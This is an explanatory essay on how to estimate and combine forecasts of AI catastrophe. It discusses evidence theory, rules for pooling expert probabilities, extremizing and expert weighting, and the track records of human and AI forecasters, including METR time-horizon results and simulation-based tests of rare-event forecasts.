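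An even split isn't obviously right either, because it depends on how the outcomes are divided. If "no catastrophe" became two outcomes, such as "AI goes well" and "AI disappoints", an equal three-way split would lower the concerned group's figure from 50 to 33 percent. Alexander's claim that someone who knew nothing about AI should give 50 percent to the destruction of the world has the same weakness. Even the die has no single correct answer. The formula gives 33 percent for a star, an even split gives 42 percent, and Laplace's rule, applied to each hidden side, gives 37 percent.

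Lohn says only that it is mathematically possible for the camps to share a Belief. Judging by their arguments, he thinks they probably don't, and that the concerned group would have a high C and the skeptics a high N. Researchers would have to ask both groups to find out.

### Combining two experts

Evidence theory has its own rules for combining people's views, separate from the usual methods of pooling probabilities. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. Suppose they put their remaining 85 and 80 percent on no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty of a catastrophe is multiplied by the other's certainty of none.

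Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed treating the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. The results also depend on what the experts meant by the part of their answer they didn't assign to catastrophe.

| What the experts' other 85 and 80 percent mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
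|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The two experts' answers of 15 and 20 percent can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. This range supports Lohn's advice to ask experts what they mean, but it also shows that these rules are of little use for forecasts already published.

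Dempster's rule treats experts as independent sources and combines estimates of 15 and 20 percent into 4.2 percent, which is lower than either. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule would if both had started at 50 percent. Each expert would then have found evidence against catastrophe, and combining that evidence lowers the probability further. But if both had started at 1 percent, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine their estimates into 81 percent. In practice, AI experts read many of the same papers, so they aren't independent. For experts who are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn recommends a different method, which gives a result between their two estimates.

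### Zadeh's paradox

A famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows how badly Dempster's rule can go wrong. One doctor is 99 percent certain that a patient has meningitis and gives 1 percent to a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99 percent certain of concussion and also gives 1 percent to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and gives it a Belief of 100 percent. Yager's rule is far more sensible here, because it gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01 percent and treats the rest as ignorance.

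The paradox arises partly because each doctor completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If we instead treat each doctor as 99 percent reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of about 49 percent each, and the tumour's falls from 100 percent to 1.5 percent. This removes the paradox, but an answer that can change so much because of a small allowance for error is a poor guide when experts disagree as sharply as they do about AI.

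Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, and the strange results they can give, are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be equally skeptical of them. They may prove less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge whether a source is reliable than whether what it says is true. His main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy.

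Plausibility could make communication worse, though. Lohn expects it may produce alarmingly high figures that lead to more aggressive policy. In the hypothetical numbers for the concerned group, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.85 percent, but the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.95 percent. A newspaper that reported only the first figure would badly mislead its readers.

His practical recommendation doesn't depend on any of the rules. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help policymakers distinguish an expert who says 10 percent after finding a lot of evidence on both sides from one who says it after finding almost none.

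## How should conflicting expert estimates be combined?

A policymaker who asks several experts for the probability of a catastrophe will usually get conflicting answers, and may need a single figure to weigh against the cost of a policy. Sensible rules for pooling, or combining several people's probabilities into one, can give very different results when the forecasts are as far apart as 20 percent and 0.12 percent, the final medians of the concerned and skeptical camps in the adversarial collaboration.

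| Rule | Calculation for forecasts p₁ … pₙ with odds o₁ … oₙ | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 10.1% |
| Median | The middle forecast, or halfway between the middle two | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooled odds = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 1.7% |
| Weighted logarithmic pool | Pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 6.2% if the 20% forecast gets three quarters of the weight |

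A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 0.12 percent to odds of about 0.0012. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, 0.0003, which is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7 percent. Combining estimates this way is called logarithmic pooling with equal weights.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher forecast. If the skeptic's forecast fell from 0.12 to 0.0012 percent, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7 to 0.17 percent. The geometric mean's sensitivity to low forecasts is useful if the skeptic has found strong evidence of safety, but it is a drawback if people state tiny probabilities carelessly. The college graduates seem to have done so, since their answers fell 600,000-fold when they were given a new format and a list of examples. A single answer of zero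 also makes the geometric mean zero, however many people disagree, and some of the tournament's superforecasters gave that answer for extinction from AI.

### How many of each camp?

When experts fall into two opposed camps, the pooled estimate also depends on how many people from each camp are invited. If an organiser invites 40 people and each gives their own camp's median, the average will be closer to the median of whichever camp has more people in the group.

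| Rule | 30 skeptics, 10 concerned | 20 of each | 10 skeptics, 30 concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.1% | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| Median | 0.12% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.45% | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The median is the least stable of these. In a group of 21, replacing one skeptic with one concerned participant could move it from 0.12 percent to 20 percent. Forecasts within each real camp vary, so the jump would be smaller, but the median would still fall in whichever camp had more members. People usually choose the median because one extreme answer can't move it far, which is a good reason when most forecasts cluster around a single value, but here they form two clusters.

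### What each rule preserves

Since the rules can give such different results, statisticians and philosophers have tried to choose between them by listing properties that a good rule should have. Dietrich and List (2014) review the main results in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. One property is unanimity, which means that if all members assign the same probabilities, the group should too. Another is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, arithmetic means, weighted or unweighted, are the only rules with both properties.

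With a logarithmic pool, the combined probability of an event can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose one expert assigns 10 percent to extinction and 10 percent to a catastrophe with survivors, while another assigns 1 percent and 19 percent. Both put the total risk at 20 percent, but a logarithmic pool that weights them equally and treats the two disasters as separate outcomes puts it at 17.5 percent. Whoever drafts the list of outcomes can therefore change the pooled risk even when the experts' estimates stay the same.

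Logarithmic pools have a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. Pooling the forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling. (Some policy writing describes it as indifference to the order in which someone consults the experts. That is a separate property, and the arithmetic mean has it too.)

In the earlier example, news that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't moves the two forecasts to 71 and 1.2 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 14.8 percent whether the forecasters pool before or after updating on the news. The arithmetic mean gives 53 percent if they pool first and 36 percent if they update first. Dietrich and List point out that when the order changes the result, someone could influence the group's answer by choosing when to release information.

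A good defense of the arithmetic mean is that new evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. Suppose the news had a 50 percent chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The concerned forecaster would then have given the news a 14 percent chance of appearing, and the skeptic about 5 percent. If their weights start equal and then change in proportion to the probability each gave the news, the concerned forecaster's weight rises to 73 percent. The weighted mean of the updated forecasts is then 53 percent, the same as if we had averaged the original forecasts first and then updated the average.

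No rule with fixed weights can have all three properties, unless it adopts one expert's opinions. The first two require an arithmetic mean, and the example shows that an arithmetic mean lacks the third. Dietrich and List conclude that the right rule depends on the pool's purpose and the information on which the opinions are based. They think arithmetic averaging can be fair to the members of a group but isn't the best way to use their evidence. They favour a logarithmic pool when everybody has the same evidence but interprets it differently.

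Even when experts all give the same probability, it may not be the right combined estimate if they have separate evidence. Suppose two engineers each watch two tests of a new device, and every test succeeds. By Laplace's rule, each engineer gives the next test a 3 in 4 chance of success. If they watched the same two tests, the pooled answer should also be 3 in 4. If they watched different tests, they have seen four successes between them, and the pooled answer should be 5 in 6, higher than either engineer's forecast.

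For separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying instead of averaging. If the experts started from the same prior odds, o₀, the pooled odds are

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) ÷ o₀ⁿ⁻¹.

The division stops the shared starting point from counting more than once. For forecasts of 20 and 0.12 percent, the rule gives 0.27 percent if both people started at 10 percent, and 23 percent if both started at 0.1 percent. The two camps probably didn't start from the same probability, so the rule is hard to apply to them.

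### Extremizing

A simpler way to allow for separate evidence is to pool the forecasts and then push the result away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which raises the odds to the power a. With a at 2.5, a pooled forecast of 70 percent becomes 89 percent, and 30 percent becomes 11.

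One reason to move the average estimate further from 50 percent is that errors near the ends of the scale have more room on one side. If the best estimate is 99 percent, a forecaster can be at most 1 point too high but up to 99 points too low, so the mean will tend to be too low. The other reason is that sensible people hedge when they know they are missing information. If many people say 60 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

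Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions from the first year of the tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered. For people who rated themselves as less expert on a question, the best power was 3.08, which improved the Brier score of their mean forecast from 0.196 to 0.139. For people who rated themselves as more expert, the best power was 2.43, and the score improved from 0.187 to 0.148. The more expert group presumably hedged less because they thought they were missing less information. The formula also improved median forecasts, which lopsided errors shouldn't affect much, and this supports the explanation about missing information. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose each power to fit the same questions they then scored.

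Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a related rule that extremizes the geometric mean of odds by raising it to a power. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, it beat several widely used methods. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, their estimate of the best power ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. A pooled forecast of 30 percent would become 27 percent at the low end of that range and 3.5 percent at the high end. The best power may also change over time as forecasters become more or less confident.

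Extremizing can mislead when experts share most of their evidence. Suppose two engineers both read about eight successful tests, and each then privately sees a different test fail. Each knows of eight successes in nine tests, so Laplace's rule gives an 82 percent chance that the next test succeeds. Applied to all ten results, the rule gives 75 percent. Extremizing the engineers' average would raise it above 82 percent, further from 75, even though the average already gives too much weight to the eight successes they share.

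Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that shared evidence weakens the case for extremizing the average forecast and can justify making it less extreme instead. They also argue that extremizing should push a forecast away from the base rate rather than from 50 percent. Where it rains on 10 percent of days, a 40 percent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 percent forecast, although it is closer to 50 percent. Their later paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that their method made the average less extreme in 18 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the data. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

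For AI catastrophe, the result of extremizing depends heavily on the starting point. Pushing the pooled 1.7 percent away from 50 percent, with a power of 2.5, gives 0.004 percent, about a thirtieth of the skeptic's own forecast. Applying the same power to the distance in odds from a base rate of 1 percent gives 3.7 percent, and from a base rate of 0.1 percent it gives 56 percent. Extremizing seems a bad idea here because there is no agreed base rate, and because both camps had spent weeks reading each other's arguments, which left little separate evidence to combine. It would be easier to defend for a panel of people from different AI laboratories who each knew unpublished results.

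### Weighting experts by their test scores

All these rules can give some experts more weight than others. The statistician Roger Cooke chooses the weights by testing the experts. In his method, known as the classical model, experts estimate the quantities of interest and also answer test questions from their own field. The researchers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range they consider 90 percent likely to contain the true value.

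Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe the two scores that determine each expert's weight. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert has a 26 percent chance of missing at least two of the true values with their 90 percent ranges, but only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing at least seven. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true values by giving very wide ones. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.

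Testing reveals large differences in accuracy between experts. *Expert Elicitation*, which covers 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate on questions about their own fields.

It is less obvious that the weights improve forecasts, because a method will look good on the questions used to set its weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this problem. In a first check on 14 studies, he found that weighting by score beat equal weighting in nine, which could easily be luck. Later checks used about 80 percent of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that score-based weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions in total. The weighted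 pools had slightly lower statistical accuracy than equal-weight pools but much narrower ranges. Cooke invented the method and is an author of both papers, though he has published the data for others to check.

Much of the benefit comes from the simpler step of asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a single best estimate. The typical error from averaging everyone's middle estimates was 1.46 times the error from pooling their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from pooling them with score-based weights. Score-based weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12 percent compared with equal weights, and the test questions included those used to set the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533,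 while the middle of their pooled distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

Using Cooke's method for AI would require suitable test questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it "fairly demanding" even in ordinary use. Researchers could ask about next year's benchmark scores, the cost of training a new model, or the number of reported accidents. But a person can predict benchmark scores well without knowing whether people will keep control of the systems that achieve them. The choice of questions might also determine which experts get the most weight. Questions about technical progress would probably favour AI researchers, while questions about how governments respond to new technology might favour superforecasters. Each group would want the test to cover what it considers important.

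This problem also exists in Cooke's established fields, but it is smaller there. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely get to observe the quantities they care about, so even the 49 studies mostly compare one set of test questions with another. But a volcano expert tested on past eruptions is at least answering questions about the same kind of event as the forecast. With transformative AI, the test questions would have to come from the period before the change being forecast.

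### One figure or two?

The case for pooling the camps' estimates is that a policymaker has to act on some view of the risk, even if no one states it. If they think one camp is right but have no idea which, they should use the arithmetic mean, for the same reason that it gave the right betting odds when the probabilities of the steps were uncertain. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues for averaging probabilities when someone can't tell which expert to trust.

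The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when forecasters weigh the same considerations and differ mainly in how strong they judge each one to be. This is less true of these camps, because they disagree about which kinds of argument to trust at all. A policymaker who must combine their estimates and has no view about who is right can therefore defend about 10 percent more easily than 1.7 percent.

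Having no view about who is right may be the wrong starting point, though. Dietrich and List mention the more thorough approach of treating the experts' forecasts as evidence and estimating how likely each forecast would be if the catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. The organisers recruited the concerned participants because they were already worried. If they would have said 20 percent in either case, their forecast is very weak evidence. The same is true of the skeptics' forecast if they would have said 0.12 percent in either case. This approach is sound in principle, but nobody knows these probabilities, and the two camps would disagree about them too.

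The main argument for reporting the camps separately is that a pooled figure can describe a view nobody holds. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Similarly, a report that gave only "10 percent" for AI catastrophe would hide that one camp puts the risk at twice that figure and the other at about one-eightieth of it. It would also hide how much a policymaker could gain by finding out which camp is right.

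Reporting the camps' figures separately lets readers pick whichever one suits them, and giving the camps equal space may suggest that they are equally large or credible. The division can also be artificial, since the collaboration's organisers chose participants for their opposing views. Where answers vary more within groups than between them, as in the larger tournament, it is better to show the whole spread of answers than to divide them into two groups.

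If the estimates really do form two clusters, it seems best to report both, say how many people are in each and how they were chosen, and let readers apply their own weights. If w is the weight on the concerned camp, the arithmetic pool is 20w + 0.12(1 − w) percent. The weight doesn't matter for a measure worth adopting whenever the risk is above 1 in 5,000, because it is justified on either camp's figure. If a measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5 percent, the camps' figures lead to different decisions, and a policymaker would need to give the concerned camp about a quarter of the weight or more to justify it.

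## Who has been shown to forecast such things well?

A policymaker deciding how much weight to give each camp would look at its past forecasts. Nobody has a track record on events as distant and rare as an AI catastrophe, but records now exist for nearer, more ordinary questions. One comes from the 2022 tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Those 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

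### The tournament's first results

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on standard tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

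| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts, though by less than it first appears. Under Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result favours them by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities, 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the outcomes are independent. They probably share a cause, faster progress in AI than either group expected. If so, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

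Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

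Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions but would have missed every AI result in the table, so a forecaster can have a good average record and still miss the largest change of the period.

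The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the extended trend.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so neither the worried participants nor the skeptical ones can claim a better short-range record. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-range questions. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about things that predictably didn't happen, measure skill only roughly, which pushes any correlation toward zero. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

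### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has started to build a more recent record. In spring 2026, its members forecast the 80 percent time horizon, METR's measure of AI ability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives an AI system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long human experts need for each. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to that time. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

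The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that experts and superforecasters had expected over eight months took less than three weeks.

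The experts' forecast for 2026 nearly matched the old trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is close to the pace since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Experts seem to have expected the trend to slow down soon, but it sped up.

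Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, when the longest 50 percent horizon on record was about five hours, she forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case progress had accelerated, and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

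METR published its next update on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If models complete week-long tasks 50 percent of the time, that matches the high end of Cotra's range a month early. If the 80 percent horizon also grew at that pace after May, it would have passed 10 hours by late November, about three times the panel's forecast for the end of the year.

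These figures are rough. The 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities are growing quickly and "getting harder to measure". Even a precisely worded forecast can be difficult to score if the technology becomes too capable for existing tests to measure.

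Forecasters also underestimated AI in mathematics. The Millennium Problems are famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came that November and relied on Anthropic's internal models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

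Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" and says that top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. This claim calls for some caution, because things with a 5 percent chance do happen, and people who list failed forecasts naturally pick surprising events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *ForecastBench-Sim* that scoring forecasts only in cases where an extreme event occurred rewards people who overstate its probability, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. For example, someone who predicts a breakthrough every month will score well if only the months with breakthroughs are counted. But the tournament and the panel chose their questions in advance, and their forecasts of AI progress were also too low.

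The panel's members change their minds as evidence arrives. In 2025 and 2026 they rated the impact they expected from AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where a 7 is comparable to credit cards and an 8 to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, whereas four months of discussion in the tournament had changed few minds.

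### Forecasts over decades

Very few studies have scored forecasts over periods as long as those in the AI debate. One is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023. It scores predictions people made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders.

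Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage at short range. Knowledge of a subject can therefore remain useful for decades, which gives some support to people who would trust AI researchers over generalists. However, Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A country's reasons for wanting a bomb may stay much the same for 25 years, while METR's measure of AI ability doubled within weeks. The nuclear result also doesn't show whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes in how much expertise helps.

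### Checking very small probabilities

Forecasts of disasters are especially hard to check because the events are rare even when the forecasters are right. Suppose one person gives an event 1 percent, another gives it 0.1 percent, and it doesn't happen. They gave this outcome 99 percent and 99.9 percent, so it favours the second person by

0.999 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.009 to 1.

That is almost no evidence, so telling them apart requires many independent questions of this kind. To combine the evidence, we multiply the ratios, or equivalently add their logarithms. If 0.1 percent is right, then 99.9 percent of questions each add ln(0.999/0.99) in the second person's favour. The other 0.1 percent, where the event happens, each subtract ln 10, because the first person gave the event ten times the probability. The average gain per question is

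0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) − 0.001 × ln 10 ≈ 0.00674.

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.00, and dividing that by 0.00674 gives about 445 questions. If 1 percent is right instead, about 213 questions are enough on average, because each event that happens is strong evidence for it.

Even with 445 questions, the result depends heavily on luck. If 0.1 percent is the right probability for each event, there is a 64 percent chance that none happens, and the evidence then favours the forecaster who said 0.1 percent by 56 to 1. There is a 29 percent chance that exactly one happens, which lowers the ratio to less than 6 to 1. If two happen, the evidence favours the wrong forecaster by nearly 2 to 1.

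The two camps in the adversarial collaboration are much further apart, so in principle it would be easier to tell which is right. About 14 independent questions would be enough if one side gave each a 20 percent chance and the other gave each 0.12 percent. But there is only one question, whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. If the century passes safely, the evidence will favour the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1 (0.9988/0.8). Dividing the century into separate years wouldn't help, because each year's forecast would be smaller and the total evidence would be the same.

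A better scoring rule can't solve this problem. If an event has a true probability of 1 in a million and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000, this hundredfold error worsens the expected Brier score by only about one hundred-millionth. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result about forecasts of quantities, such as the number of deaths in a disaster. No proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, the part that covers extreme values. The true distribution may still get the best expected score, but some forecasts with badly wrong tails come arbitrarily close to that score. Allen and colleagues prove that using a set of scoring rules doesn't get around the difficulty.

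Allen and colleagues propose checking forecasts of extremes separately. The first check is whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as forecast, and the second is whether those that pass it exceed it by as much as forecast. Both are needed because a forecaster could be right about how large severe floods are but expect them ten times too often. They tested the method on forecasts of European rainfall, where weather stations record many heavy storms, but there are no AI catastrophes on record to check forecasts against.

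### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer many questions cheaply, so they can build a track record faster than people can. On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses questions about published data, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to score better than the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information,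 and combines forecasts from several models.

This comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Warren Hatch, who heads Good Judgment, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the AI systems are answering completely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some systems may be copying market prices. If so, they are relying on the skill of the people whose bets set those prices. The paper cites a correlation of 0.994 between market prices and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5.

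Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which ten professional forecasters compete with a team of the ten best bots. A zero in the table would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
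| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. In spring, the Metaculus analysis put the 95 percent interval for the bots' score between −4.87 and 2.37, so the bots may already have been slightly ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, although bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

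Bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup as of late August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because people and AI systems don't compete strictly head to head in them. He thinks the systems' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. In half an hour, he writes, an AI system can do research and analysis that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. This advantage is smaller for questions about transformative AI, because there are no election returns or newsletters from comparable cases to read.

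### Replaying simulated worlds

Simulations can help test forecasts of rare events, which have few real examples. A researcher can pause a simulated world, ask for forecasts, and run it forward from the same point a thousand times. If a disaster occurs in 15 of the runs, its probability is about 1.5 percent, and the researcher can compare a forecast with that figure instead of with a single outcome.

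Lee and colleagues tested 24 AI models this way in three programs. One was Micropolis, a version of the city-building game *SimCity*. The models read a report on a city's history and current state, then gave probabilities for 25 events, including disasters, over each of four periods of up to ten game years. They did this for 15 cities, at two points in each city's history, which made 3,000 questions in total. In 940 of them, the event had a true probability above zero but no higher than 5 percent.

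All 24 models overestimated the probability of these rare events. The average true probability was 1.5 percent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. Every model would have done better by answering 5 percent each time, although choosing that answer requires knowing that all the events were rare. Eight models did worse than a simple base rate from other cities. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five civilisations compete, the average true probability of the rare events was 2 percent, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13 to 34 percent.

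Some of this error comes from how the researchers selected the questions. The models received only a written report, while the true probability depended on everything in the simulation. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but one has a 1 percent chance of a disaster and the other has 19 percent. A perfect forecaster with only the report would say 10 percent for both. If a test kept only the city with the low true probability, that forecaster would seem to overrate disasters tenfold. But this can't explain why some models' forecasts averaged six times as high as others', since all of them received the same reports. More capable models generally exaggerated less. Lee and colleagues ran most models on their lowest reasoning setting, so specialised forecasting systems might do better.

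The models made a different mistake with quantities that grow, giving too little probability to high values. In FreeCiv, they gave a level for each quantity that it should have had at most a 25 percent chance of exceeding, but at the longest range the outcomes exceeded it 56 percent of the time. In real records of measles in American states between 1928 and 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded that level 82 percent of the time. An AI system asked about its own technology could therefore give too much probability to a named disaster and too little to very rapid progress, as the human forecasters did in 2022. Nobody knows which error would matter more for an estimate of AI catastrophe.

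### Conditional and distant questions

Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts. In FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues asked models for a probability, then revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they misjudged how much to revise them, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Much of the error came from their initial forecasts. Someone who knew the true starting probability and ignored the new fact would have had an average error score of 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the models.

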